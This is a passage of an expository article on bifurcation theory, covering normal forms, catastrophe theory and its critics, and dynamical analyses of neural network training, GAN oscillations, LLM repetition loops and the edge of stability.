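Substituting z = w + c|w|²w gives w′ = iw + b|w|²w to third order. The constant c cancels, so no choice of c can remove the |w|²w term. As with a force acting on a vibration, a term's effect builds up only if it keeps time with the motion. The term w² rotates twice for each rotation of w, so it pushes the motion alternately outward and inward, and the effects cancel over each cycle. The term |w|²w rotates together with w, so its effect builds up from cycle to cycle. The only other terms that do this are |w|⁴w, |w|⁶w and so on, which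 is why the equation for the amplitude contains only odd powers. The equation that remains after these changes is the normal form, the simplest equation that reproduces the bifurcation.

Removing quadratic terms can create new cubic ones. The equation

z′ = (m + i)z + z² + i|z|²

has no cubic term, but removing both quadratic terms produces one with a first Lyapunov coefficient of −1, so the onset is soft. (As before, a negative coefficient means a soft onset for a Hopf bifurcation.) Replacing i|z|² with −i|z|² changes the coefficient to +1 and makes the onset hard.

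*Introduction to bifurcation theory* (Crawford, 1991) points out that the structure of a normal form can be found without calculating its coefficients. The critical eigenvalues alone determine which outcomes are possible. Finding out which one will occur requires the coefficients, which must come from a model of the particular system or from measurements.

### Which bifurcations should one expect?

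A bifurcation is generic if it still occurs after any slight change to the equations. This matters because no model is exactly right. Varying a single control parameter can generally satisfy only one condition at a time, such as a real eigenvalue reaching zero or a complex pair reaching the imaginary axis. Meeting two conditions at once, such as a Hopf bifurcation whose first Lyapunov coefficient is also zero, generally requires adjusting a second parameter.

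In a system that changes continuously and has no special structure, an equilibrium therefore loses stability in one of two ways. It vanishes in a fold (or saddle-node) bifurcation when a real eigenvalue reaches zero, or it undergoes a Hopf bifurcation when a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis. Crawford shows that an equilibrium can't vanish unless zero is an eigenvalue, so it survives a Hopf bifurcation as an unstable state.

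Symmetry makes other types of bifurcation possible. A perfectly straight column under a heavy load is equally likely to buckle to the left or to the right. The simplest equation with this symmetry is x′ = p x − x³. In its pitchfork bifurcation, the straight position loses stability when p becomes positive, and two mirror-image resting states appear at ±√p.

A slight imperfection destroys the pitchfork. If a constant push of 0.01 acts on the column, the equation becomes

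x′ = 0.01 + p x − x³

The column is then already displaced by 0.22 at p = 0 and bends further in the same direction as p rises, without any bifurcation. Resting states on the other side appear only at p = 0.088, in a saddle-node bifurcation. A Hopf bifurcation survives a small constant push, which only moves the resting position and the critical value slightly, so real structures can still have one despite their irregularities.

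A process that advances in steps, which mathematicians call a map, has different stability limits. Each step multiplies a small disturbance by an eigenvalue, so the resting state is stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. An eigenvalue can reach this limit at 1, at −1 or as part of a complex pair. At −1, a flip bifurcation occurs. An example is

next x = −(1 + m)x + x³

For small positive m, the state settles into alternating between √m and −√m. A complex pair produces a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation, in which successive states move around a closed loop. Crawford notes that this is the only one of these basic types in which the higher-order terms left out of the normal form can change the behavior qualitatively.

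| Type | Setting | Critical eigenvalue | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | Continuous, no special structure | 0 | The resting state disappears and the system moves far away |
| Hopf | Continuous, no special structure | Imaginary pair | Vibration at a nonzero frequency, starting gently or with a jump |
| Transcritical | Continuous, with a resting state that exists at every parameter value | 0 | Two resting states meet and exchange stability |
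| Pitchfork | Continuous, with mirror symmetry | 0 | The system moves to one side without vibrating, gently or with a jump |
| Flip | Steps | −1 | States alternate between two values, or jump away |
| Neimark-Sacker | Steps | Complex pair with absolute value 1 | States circle the old resting state, or jump away |

The saddle-node, transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations also occur in maps, where the critical eigenvalue is 1 instead of 0. Recording the state of a continuous system's repeating motion once per cycle produces a map, and its eigenvalues show whether the motion is stable. Training a neural network by gradient descent is already a map, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) applies center manifolds and the flip bifurcation to it.

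### What the shared equations leave out

Systems with the same type of bifurcation share certain exponents, such as the 1/2 in the square-root law for a soft Hopf bifurcation. These exponents can also help identify the type before the change happens. As a system approaches a Hopf bifurcation, its recovery rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, it falls as the square root of that distance. When the distance shrinks to a hundredth of its former value, the recovery rate falls to a hundredth near a Hopf bifurcation but only to a tenth near a saddle-node.

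But these exponents are the same for all systems of a given type, so they don't determine the numbers that differ between systems. At 0.01 past the critical value, van der Pol's oscillator has an amplitude of 0.2, while the prey population in Kuznetsov's example swings by about 0.14. The critical value depends on the strength of the feedback in van der Pol's oscillator and on feeding rates in Kuznetsov's example.

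The mechanism also remains an open question. On the Millennium Bridge, for example, pedestrians could have produced the same negative damping either by falling into step or by keeping their balance.

Far from onset, the normal form may no longer apply. For Parkinson's square bar, the cubic term describes the gentle onset of galloping but does not predict the jump at a higher wind speed, which depends on fifth- and seventh-order terms.

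### How does a bifurcation differ from a phase transition?

In statistical physics, a phase transition is a change in the collective behaviour of a vast number of interacting, randomly fluctuating parts, as when heated iron loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. People often use the term loosely to mean a bifurcation. However, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many parts, whereas a bifurcation can be perfectly sharp in an equation with a single variable.

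The two ideas meet in mean-field models, which replace the influence of each atom's neighbours with the average over all atoms. In the simplest such model of a magnet, the magnetization M, as a fraction of its maximum, satisfies

M = tanh(M T₀/T)

where T is the temperature and T₀ its critical value. Above T₀, the only solution is zero. Below it, two mirror-image solutions branch off, and their size is approximately √(3(1 − T/T₀)). This is a pitchfork bifurcation with its usual square root. Economists have borrowed the method as well. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, describes mean-field models of interacting traders or firms in which bifurcations represent phase transitions.

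Averaging leaves out the way neighbouring atoms fluctuate together. These shared fluctuations extend over distances that grow without limit as the temperature approaches T₀, and they can change the exponent. For a flat square grid of atoms in which only nearest neighbours interact, the exact solution gives an exponent of 1/8 instead of 1/2. At 1 percent below the critical temperature, the exact magnetization is 69 percent of its maximum, while the mean-field formula gives 17 percent. In the three-dimensional version of the model, the exponent is about 0.33.

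The exponent of a phase transition depends on how the parts are connected, and a smooth equation for the average can give the wrong value. Averaging is easier to justify for the synchronization models of the Millennium Bridge, in which walkers affect one another only through the deck they all share.

### Catastrophe theory and its critics

In the 1970s, some mathematicians claimed that a short list of standard forms could explain sudden changes in almost any field. The French mathematician René Thom had studied systems whose state always moves downhill on a potential, a function that works like the height of a landscape. For up to four control parameters, Thom's classification contains seven typical patterns of sudden change, the "elementary catastrophes". The simplest is the fold. The most widely used is the cusp, which the equation for the imperfect column produces if the push h can vary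 along with p:

x′ = h + p x − x³

When p is positive and h lies between −2(p/3)^(3/2) and 2(p/3)^(3/2), the system has two stable resting states. Moving h slowly back and forth across this whole range produces jumps and hysteresis. None of the seven patterns is a Hopf bifurcation, because a state that always moves downhill can never return to where it was and so can't keep oscillating.

Christopher Zeeman built a machine that shows the cusp. It is a cardboard disk that turns on a pivot, with two rubber bands attached near its edge. The far end of one band is fixed, and the operator moves the far end of the other. At certain positions of the moving end, the disk suddenly swings across. These positions form a diamond-shaped curve with four cusps. The potential is the elastic energy of the rubber bands, which one can calculate.

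Zeeman's 1976 Scientific American article *Catastrophe Theory* used the same cusp to describe aggression in dogs, with rage and fear as the two control parameters. Zeeman got the idea of reading them from the dog's open mouth and flattened ears from the animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz. As an angry dog becomes more frightened, it keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly flees. Zeeman offered similar models of arguments and self-pity, and suggested that the theory's most important applications might be in biology and the social sciences.

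In the dog model, Zeeman inferred the whole surface from the observation that a dog both angry and frightened will either attack or flee. This is weak evidence for a cusp, because many other equations also have two stable states over part of their range. The exponents are also hard to test. The square-root law still holds after a smooth change of scale, but a ranking of behaviour from fleeing to attacking has no natural scale on which to measure an exponent.

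Thom accepted this kind of inference openly. In *Continuous models*, he describes the method as assuming that a differential model exists and drawing conclusions from that alone, without knowing what the model is.

In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature*. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) argues that many of the models only restate that sudden changes occur. According to Rosser, the critics also objected to arbitrary measurements and to assumptions that the systems did not meet, such as the existence of a potential.

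Among other things, they criticized Zeeman's model of disturbances at Gartree Prison in England in 1972. The model added up cases of sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits to measure "tension", and punishments and segregation to measure "alienation". Rosser finds most of the criticism valid.

Rosser disagrees with critics of Zeeman's 1974 model of stock-market crashes. In that model, a market becomes unstable when too many traders follow price trends instead of judging what shares are worth. Zahler and Sussmann called it unscientific because the trend followers did not have rational expectations. After US share prices fell 22 percent in one day in October 1987, models with several kinds of traders became common, and economists increasingly cited Zeeman's. This supports Zeeman's choice of mechanism, but it provides little evidence about the cusp because most of the newer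 models don't use catastrophe theory.

Defenders replied in Nature and Science before the end of 1977. *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (Poston, 1978) cites letters that pointed out errors and misquotations in the critique, and notes that later papers on one of the disputed models, of how proteins lose their shape, had already answered some of the objections. Thom eventually conceded that the main criticism of the models' practical usefulness was "in essence well founded", but continued to defend the theory as a way of classifying similar situations. In interviews quoted in *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (Solving for Pattern, 2014), he recalls taking it as a compliment when the theory was charged with being only a metaphor.

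The mathematician Ian Stewart, another defender, drew a more useful distinction in his contribution to Johnson and Lacher's *Catastrophe Theory* (1983), a report for the US Office of Naval Research. Researchers in physics deduce a catastrophe from equations they already have, whereas those in the social sciences usually observe a sudden change and propose a catastrophe to describe it. Stewart considered the physical applications sound, but wrote that most of the social models were speculative and that few researchers had tested theirs against data.

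This distinction separates Zeeman's disk from Zeeman's dog, although Zeeman modeled both with the same equation. Johnson and Lacher recommended that the Navy fund further social-science applications only if the proposals named the variables, argued that the model was plausible, and explained which variables the researchers would measure and how.

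## Can a neural network sustain an oscillation of its own?

The update rule of a neural network in training is its equation of motion, so one can check directly whether a Hopf bifurcation is possible. Zeeman, in contrast, had to guess at the equations behind a dog's behaviour.

### One network going downhill

If the steps are very small, gradient descent is close to a continuous motion in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss in that weight. Suppose there are only two weights, and let u and v be their small displacements from an equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, any such system obeys

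u′ = p u + q v

v′ = r u + s v

where p, q, r and s are constants. The eigenvalues are

(p + s)/2 ± √((p − s)²/4 + q r)

The eigenvalues can be complex only if q and r have opposite signs, as the two coupling forces did in the flutter example. In gradient descent, q and r both equal minus the same second derivative of the loss, so their product can't be negative and both eigenvalues are real. The same is true for any number of weights, because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. A Hopf bifurcation requires a pair of complex eigenvalues, so it can't occur in continuous gradient descent.

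It also can't have a large oscillation that begins in some other way, because the state always moves downhill, as in Thom's catastrophes. Giving each weight its own fixed learning rate doesn't make oscillation possible, because the loss still falls.

### Momentum adds inertia but no energy

Many training methods use momentum, which means that they move the weights along a running average of past gradients. In the continuous limit, the weights then behave like a heavy ball rolling with friction:

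w″ + c w′ + S w = 0

Here w is the displacement along one direction, c is the friction and S is the curvature of the loss. The equation has the same form as that of a mast in still air, so any complex eigenvalues have real part −c/2, whatever the curvature. Higher curvature makes the oscillation faster but does not make it grow. The equilibrium loses stability only if S becomes negative, which is a static instability. Uneven friction, which can destabilize a wing, is harmless here because the sum of the loss and the kinetic energy falls whenever the weights move.

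Actual training advances in steps. If the running average gives a weight of b to the past and 1 − b to the newest gradient, the eigenvalues z satisfy

z² − (1 + b − (1 − b)ηS) z + b = 0

where η is the learning rate. The product of the two eigenvalues is b, so a complex pair always has an absolute value of √b, which is below 1. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, follows the eigenvalues for the common choice b = 0.9. They are complex over almost the whole stable range, and disturbances shrink by about 5 percent per step. Just below the stability limit, at ηS = 38, the pair turns into two negative real numbers, one of which reaches −1 at the limit. This is a flip bifurcation, in which the weights start to alternate from step to step.

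These results assume that every step uses the same loss, but in practice each gradient usually comes from a small random batch of examples. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis by Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto in which the noise from these batches can keep the weights circulating. That motion depends on continual random noise, so it is not a self-excited oscillation in the sense used here.

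### Two learners with opposite goals

The symmetry disappears when two learners are trained on different objectives. The best-known case is a generative adversarial network, in which one network (the generator) produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and another (the discriminator) is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Training adjusts one network's weights to lower a function and the other's to raise it.

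For a minimal example, give each learner a single weight, x or y, and let the function be

f = x y − (m/2)(x² − y²) + (x⁴ − y⁴)/4

If x moves down the slope of f while y moves up it, the equations are

x′ = m x − y − x³

y′ = x + m y − y³

The term x y has a minus sign in the first equation and a plus sign in the second because one learner follows its slope downhill and the other uphill. The eigenvalues at rest are m ± i, so this complex pair crosses the imaginary axis when m passes zero.

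To find the size of the oscillation, let r be the distance from rest. The coupling terms cancel when one calculates how r changes, which leaves

r r′ = m r² − (x⁴ + y⁴)

Over one turn of a nearly circular motion, x⁴ + y⁴ averages ¾ r⁴, so the amplitude follows r′ = m r − ¾ r³. The first Lyapunov coefficient is therefore −¾, and its negative sign means the onset is soft. The steady amplitude is √(4m/3), which is about 0.115 at m = 0.01 and 0.231 at m = 0.04. One turn takes about 6.3 units of time.

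Holding y at zero stops the oscillation, and x then settles at √m or −√m. The example resembles flutter in this respect, but in flutter the coupling supplied the energy, whereas here it only rotates the point (x, y) and the growth comes from m.

A penalty on large weights works as damping. Adding (k/2)(x² − y²) to f replaces m with m − k, so a strong enough penalty brings both learners to rest. Larger training steps can have the opposite effect. For f = x y alone, if both learners update at the same moment with a step size of 0.2, their distance from rest grows by about 2 percent per step. If they take turns, they circle with no overall change in distance. A third method, extragradient, takes a trial step and uses the gradient there to make the real step, which shrinks the distance by about 2 percent. With simultaneous steps of 0.2, the full example loses stability at about m = −0.10 instead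 of 0, through a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation, the step-by-step counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation.

### Evidence from training with several learners

*Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports these three outcomes in a very simple adversarial network trained on 50,000 small photographs. Simultaneous updates spiralled outward, alternating updates settled into a cycle, and extragradient converged. Adding a penalty to the simultaneous method produced a stable cycle that shrank as the penalty grew and vanished at a penalty strength between 0.4 and 0.6.

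A version with only two weights was analysed in full. With a step size of 0.2, the cycle vanished at a penalty of 0.269, and the first Lyapunov coefficient was negative, so the onset was soft. In another two-variable example, the coefficient was positive, and below the critical coupling small disturbances died out but larger ones did not.

With the loss that Grimmer and colleagues write down for the two-weight network, however, the discriminator's own curvature damps the motion, so the equilibrium would be stable without any penalty. Their critical value follows if the learners' goals are swapped, so that the discriminator is trained to mislabel examples and the generator is trained to prevent this. The calculation is still a sound example of a Hopf bifurcation between two opposed learners, but it doesn't show that a standard adversarial network of this kind would oscillate.

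Cycles can also persist despite common remedies. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) tried several on a small adversarial example, including a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, momentum, and extra training for the discriminator. Some weakened the oscillation, but none removed it.

More recent work studies learners that play games against each other. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analysed actor-critic learning, in which each learner estimates the value of its possible actions and gradually shifts toward the better ones. One of their games is a form of matching pennies, where one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. Let z₁ and z₂ be the logarithms of each player's odds of choosing heads. If the players care only about immediate rewards, then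 near even odds their equations become

z₁′ = z₂/2 − c z₁

z₂′ = −z₁/2 − c z₂

where c is the strength of exploration, a bonus for keeping choices random. The eigenvalues are −c ± i/2, so exploration is a form of damping.

Without exploration, the players go round in closed cycles whose size depends on where they started, so these aren't limit cycles, just as the swings of an undamped pendulum aren't. Exploration can't be negative in this model, so the pair of eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis but never crosses it. When the players gave great weight to future rewards, the motion became chaotic, but exploration with c = 0.1 brought them to rest from all ten sampled starting points. Geng and colleagues prove more generally that, in such games, an equilibrium in which every action has some probability is stable exactly when the exploration strength exceeds the largest growth rate produced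 by the feedback between learners.

A complete Hopf bifurcation appears in *Game-Theoretic Area Coverage Control with Cooperative-Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which models an agent and an adversary following the gradient of one function in opposite directions. In some versions of the problem, a limit cycle appears when the agent responds too weakly relative to the adversary, but in others the equilibrium is stable for every ratio of their response strengths.

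A delay can have the same effect without an opponent. In the equation u′(t) = −b u(t − τ), a correction based on old information starts an oscillation when the delay τ exceeds π/(2b), a quarter of the oscillation's period. Airy's delayed force on a membrane was also most effective when the delay was a quarter of a cycle. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reduces a group of adapting agents to an equation of this kind near rest and proves that the onset is soft.

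A cycle between learners doesn't always begin at a Hopf bifurcation. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), players compete for position along a line. As each player's reach narrows, the original equilibrium loses stability through a pitchfork bifurcation, and the players move into separate clusters. With three players and a short enough reach, they instead keep circulating. This cycle appears under both gradient ascent and Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, so it isn't specific to one algorithm. Like the other game studies, this one uses only a few variables or small tables of values, so it is weak evidence about how often large networks cycle.

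### When output becomes the next input

A trained network can also oscillate while its weights stay fixed, if its output feeds back into its input. In *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours*, Dack, Plesa and Ouldridge (2026) trained a simulated chemical system, mathematically a recurrent neural network, to imitate a soft Hopf bifurcation with a critical value of 2. The trained network had only five artificial neurons and began to oscillate at 2.14. A neural network can therefore be trained to have a genuine Hopf bifurcation.

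A language model has a different kind of feedback. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The network gives every possible token a score, and a sampling program turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. If a token's score is Δ below the highest score, that token is e^(−Δ/T) times as likely to be chosen as the highest-scoring one. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score.

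At low temperatures, a language model may repeat a passage until it reaches the length limit. Farid tested two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and found that at zero temperature 37 of 40 prompts led to a loop in each. In GPT-2, the repeated passage was between 4 and 53 tokens long.

To leave a loop, the sampling program has to pick a token other than the one that continues it. At low temperatures, the chance of escape per cycle is proportional to e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the smallest score gap in the cycle between the continuing token and a rival. This is the Arrhenius law, which in physics describes how often noise of strength T throws a particle over a barrier of height Δ. When Farid estimated Δ from how escape depended on temperature, the estimate typically differed from the gap in the scores by 6 or 7 percent.

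The gap grows as the loop continues, because every repetition adds evidence that the text is repetitive. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, these gaps would make the next most likely token 49 percent, 0.9 percent and 0.07 percent as likely as the repeated one. The gap eventually levels off, typically at about 4.2, so the model can still leave the loop, but the generation may end first.

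When Farid let GPT-2 generate 200 tokens freely, 68 percent of the texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. Larger models in the Pythia family needed a higher temperature to leave a loop, about 50 percent higher at 1 billion weights than at 70 million.

### Is a repetition loop a self-excited oscillation?

The sampling program is the closest equivalent to a steady source, since it keeps running the same network at the same temperature. It imposes no rhythm longer than one token, and the text determines when the repeated phrase starts again. The loop also counts as self-excited under Den Hartog's clamping test, because if one holds the preceding text fixed, the network gives the same probabilities every time and the loop stops.

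But most of the elements of a Hopf bifurcation are missing. Tokens are discrete, so a loop has no amplitude that could grow from zero, and small disturbances have no growth rate. The period is set by the number of tokens in the repeated phrase, whereas in a Hopf bifurcation it is set by the imaginary part of an eigenvalue. The full input also grows with every token, so the system never returns to an earlier state, even when its recent text repeats.

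Farid found no fixed critical value for temperature, though it could serve as a control parameter. A typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and 1,024 cycles at 0.40. Loops become rarer at higher temperatures because random choices interrupt them sooner, not because a state of rest gains or loses stability.

A sharp threshold does appear if the program discards unlikely tokens before choosing. A common rule, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a limit such as 90 percent. If the repeated token alone reaches that limit, the program discards every alternative. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that the loop can't end if this happens at every position from then on, whereas sampling without a cutoff always leaves some chance of ending it. They repeated sentences and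 other short passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Under the 90 percent rule, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none without the rule. The threshold comes from the cutoff in the sampling program, so it is not a bifurcation of the network.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Loops can also form between whole texts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings, so each text resembled the one from two rounds earlier.

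The score for this similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the wording repeats exactly every second round. It was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching between four models or four prompts did not break the pattern. Raising the temperature made successive texts differ more, but the alternation persisted until the output became nonsense. Swapping words in 5 percent of the text after each round had more effect, lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.62.

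A flip bifurcation can also produce alternation between two states, but Wang and colleagues did not find a parameter value at which a single, unchanging paraphrase became unstable. The task itself offers a simpler explanation. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, and the previous wording is already a good paraphrase of the current one. When the researchers also supplied the previous version and required the new text to differ from both, the models settled into a cycle of three, which suggests that the instructions largely set the period.

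### A continuous version of the loop

Bifurcation theory applies more directly when a continuously varying state replaces the chosen token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, did this by feeding back the average of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. (Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network.) The prompt and the amount of text fed back stay fixed, so this loop has ordinary eigenvalues.

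Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed push to the network's internal state. In a model with half a billion weights, the loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic. Cycles appeared and disappeared through saddle-node bifurcations, and their periods doubled repeatedly on the way to chaos. Jones proved that stable cycles of two, three and eight steps exist for selected parameter values.

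This loop can cycle only because it includes the network. Its response to a small disturbance is the product of two matrices. The matrix from the conversion of scores into an average token is symmetric, while the one from the network generally is not. Without the network, each step would lower an energy, so the loop could not cycle, just as continuous gradient descent cannot. However, the cycles Jones analysed in detail don't begin at a Hopf bifurcation. Ordinary text generation is also a different system, because it selects one token at a time and its input keeps growing.

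## What happens when gradient descent crosses its stability limit?

Gradient descent with very small steps can't oscillate, because the loss always falls. Larger steps can overshoot a minimum and land on the opposite slope. If the overshoot is large enough, each step ends farther from the minimum than it began. The learning rate at which this starts depends on the curvature of the loss.

### One step on a parabola

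Suppose the loss depends on a single weight x as L = S x²/2, where S is the curvature. The slope is S x, so one step with learning rate η gives

next x = x − η S x = (1 − ηS) x

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1. For a positive curvature, this requires

ηS < 2

With S = 100, a learning rate of 0.019 makes the factor −0.9, so the weight crosses the minimum at every step but lands closer to it each time. A learning rate of 0.021 makes the factor −1.1, and the distance from the minimum grows almost sevenfold in 20 steps.

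In a network with many weights, the curvature of the loss differs from one direction to another. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Near a minimum, gradient descent acts on each of these directions separately, so the one with the largest curvature becomes unstable first. That largest curvature is the sharpness S, and the stability limit is S = 2/η. At this limit the factor 1 − ηS equals −1, which is the condition for a flip bifurcation.

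### A loss with two valleys

On a parabola, the weight moves away forever once the learning rate is past the limit. Other losses can stop it, because their curvature changes with distance from the minimum. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, solves the case

L = (x² − 1)²/4

which has minima at 1 and −1. One step gives

next x = x − η x(x² − 1)

The curvature is 3x² − 1, or 2 at each minimum, so the minima lose stability at a learning rate of 1. At 1.1, a weight that starts near 1 moves away from it but soon settles into alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12. The curvature at these points is 0.99 and 2.74, below and above the stability limit of 1.82 for this learning rate. The alternation is stable because a small deviation from it shrinks to 18 percent of its size every two steps.

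The distance between the two points is √(1 − 1/η), which is 0.10 at a learning rate of 1.01 and 0.20 at 1.04. The alternation therefore starts small and grows with the square root of how far the learning rate is past its critical value, as in a soft Hopf bifurcation. The table shows what happens to a weight that starts near a minimum.

| Learning rate | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.83 | Reaches a minimum, with the loss falling at every step |
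| 0.83 to 1 | Reaches a minimum, though the loss can rise at some steps from some starting points |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Repeats every 4 steps, then every 8, 16 and so on |
| 1.302 to 2 | Often chaotic; above 1.598 it can cross between the valleys |
| Above 2 | Almost always escapes to infinity |

### What Cohen and colleagues found

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that neural networks often train at this limit. They used full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each gradient from the entire training set. As Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) summarize in *Self-Stabilization*, the sharpness rose during most of training until it reached 2/η, a process called progressive sharpening, and then stayed near that value. The loss moved up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues called this regime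 the edge of stability.

In an example from Damian and colleagues, a small network learned to classify photographs with a learning rate of 0.02. Its sharpness reached the limit of 100 after about 2,200 steps and then hovered there. The parabola model predicts that any further rise would make training diverge.

According to *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), researchers had already reported parts of this behavior in 2018: training bounces between the walls of a valley in the loss, and the learning rate and batch size set the highest sharpness it reaches.

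### Why training survives

Suppose the weights alternate between a distance x on one side of the valley floor and the same distance on the other. The loss averaged over the two positions is approximately

L + S x²/2

where L and S are the loss and sharpness at the midpoint. The extra term makes sharp regions more costly when the swing is large, so gradient descent moves the midpoint toward lower sharpness. Itin compares this to a pendulum that can stand upright if its pivot vibrates fast enough, because in both cases a fast oscillation creates a force on a slow motion.

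Damian and colleagues call the effect self-stabilization and describe it with two equations. If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, then

next x = −(1 + ηy) x

next y = y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the square of the sharpness's slope.

For example, let α and β both be 1 and the limit be 100, and suppose x is 0.1 when the sharpness passes the limit. The swing then grows, but at first it is too small to stop the sharpness from rising. When x reaches √(2α/β), or 1.41, the sharpness peaks at about 102.1 and begins to fall. The swing keeps growing until the sharpness is back at 100, when x is about 3.8. The swing then shrinks while the sharpness drops to about 97.9, after which progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again.

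Once the rapid change of sign is removed, these are the equations of a classical predator-prey model. The size of the model's cycle depends on where it starts, so it isn't a limit cycle.

Meanwhile, the weights keep moving downhill in the other directions. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training closely follows the path it would take if sharpness could not exceed 2/η. Their experiments on standard networks matched the predictions.

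The analysis assumes that only one direction is unstable, which isn't always true. Farid trained a small transformer and found several Hessian eigenvalues 5 to 14 percent above 2/η, but the curvature along the actual step was equal to 2/η. A sharpness above the limit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training will diverge.

### Adaptive steps and small batches

Language models are usually trained with AdamW, a version of the optimizer Adam. Adam uses momentum and divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. The sharpness that determines stability is measured after this rescaling. In full-batch training with a momentum of 0.9, it tends to settle near 38/η, the same limit as for momentum alone.

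The rescaling can also keep the weights from diverging. In *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold*, Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues (2026) studied RMSProp, a related optimizer without momentum, on losses shaped like a parabola in several dimensions. Plain gradient descent diverges on such a loss when it exceeds its stability limit. With RMSProp, large gradients also shrink later steps, and Loh and colleagues proved that the weights always end up in a region whose size is proportional to the learning rate.

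Just above the critical value, the weights can alternate between two points. In numerical work at higher learning rates, a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation often replaced this alternation with motion around closed loops. This kind of bifurcation can therefore occur without two opposed learners if the optimizer adapts its steps.

When training uses small random batches, the curvature varies from batch to batch, so the sharpness of the full loss no longer determines stability on its own. Cai and colleagues instead tested stability with a simulation. They took a saved state of a language model, replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, and ran the optimizer from there at several learning rates. They considered the model to be at the edge of stability if the simulation began to diverge at about the learning rate used in training.

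The tests covered more than 3,000 saved states from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. The edge of stability was common, but it was absent at small batch sizes, and a large enough cut in the learning rate moved training away from it for the rest of the run. A peak learning rate of 0.04 was on average about ten times the critical value, and it led to a worse final loss.

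*A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, a 2026 paper on the same approximation, notes that reducing the batch size can also make the approximation diverge. This seems to contradict the absence of the edge at small batch sizes, but Cai and colleagues adjusted the learning rate along with the batch size.

Cai and colleagues found directions in which the loss curves downward throughout training, and had to cancel them before they could run the simulation. A state with downward curvature isn't a minimum, so the models, unlike the weight in the double-well example, were not close to losing a stable resting state, although their sharpest directions behaved similarly.

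### When is the flip bifurcation soft?

A network with more weights than it needs usually has a continuous surface of minima. Gan treats motion along this surface separately from motion toward and away from it. Crossing the limit causes a flip bifurcation in the motion toward and away from the surface. If the bifurcation's first Lyapunov coefficient is positive, the weights settle into a small, stable alternation. (In the usual convention for flip bifurcations, a positive coefficient means a soft onset, the opposite of the convention for Hopf bifurcations.) The alternation also pushes the weights along the surface toward lower sharpness. Once the sharpness is below the limit, the alternation dies out and training can converge.

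With a single weight, the coefficient has the same sign as

3(L‴)² − L″ L⁗

where the primes denote derivatives at the minimum. For the double well this is 3 × 36 − 2 × 6 = 96, so the onset is soft. For L = x²/2 + x⁴/4, whose curvature increases away from the minimum, it is −6. The onset is then hard. At a learning rate of 1.9, just below the limit of 2, any displacement larger than 0.23 already makes the weight diverge.

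Gan proved that gradient descent can converge exactly at the limit, where the classical guarantee no longer applies. The weights must start close enough to a minimum with a positive coefficient, and the sharpness must change along the valley floor there. The proof also assumes that each minimum has a single sharpest direction and that the loss is flat only along the floor. It applies only near the minima, whereas Cohen and colleagues' networks reached the limit while their loss was still falling.

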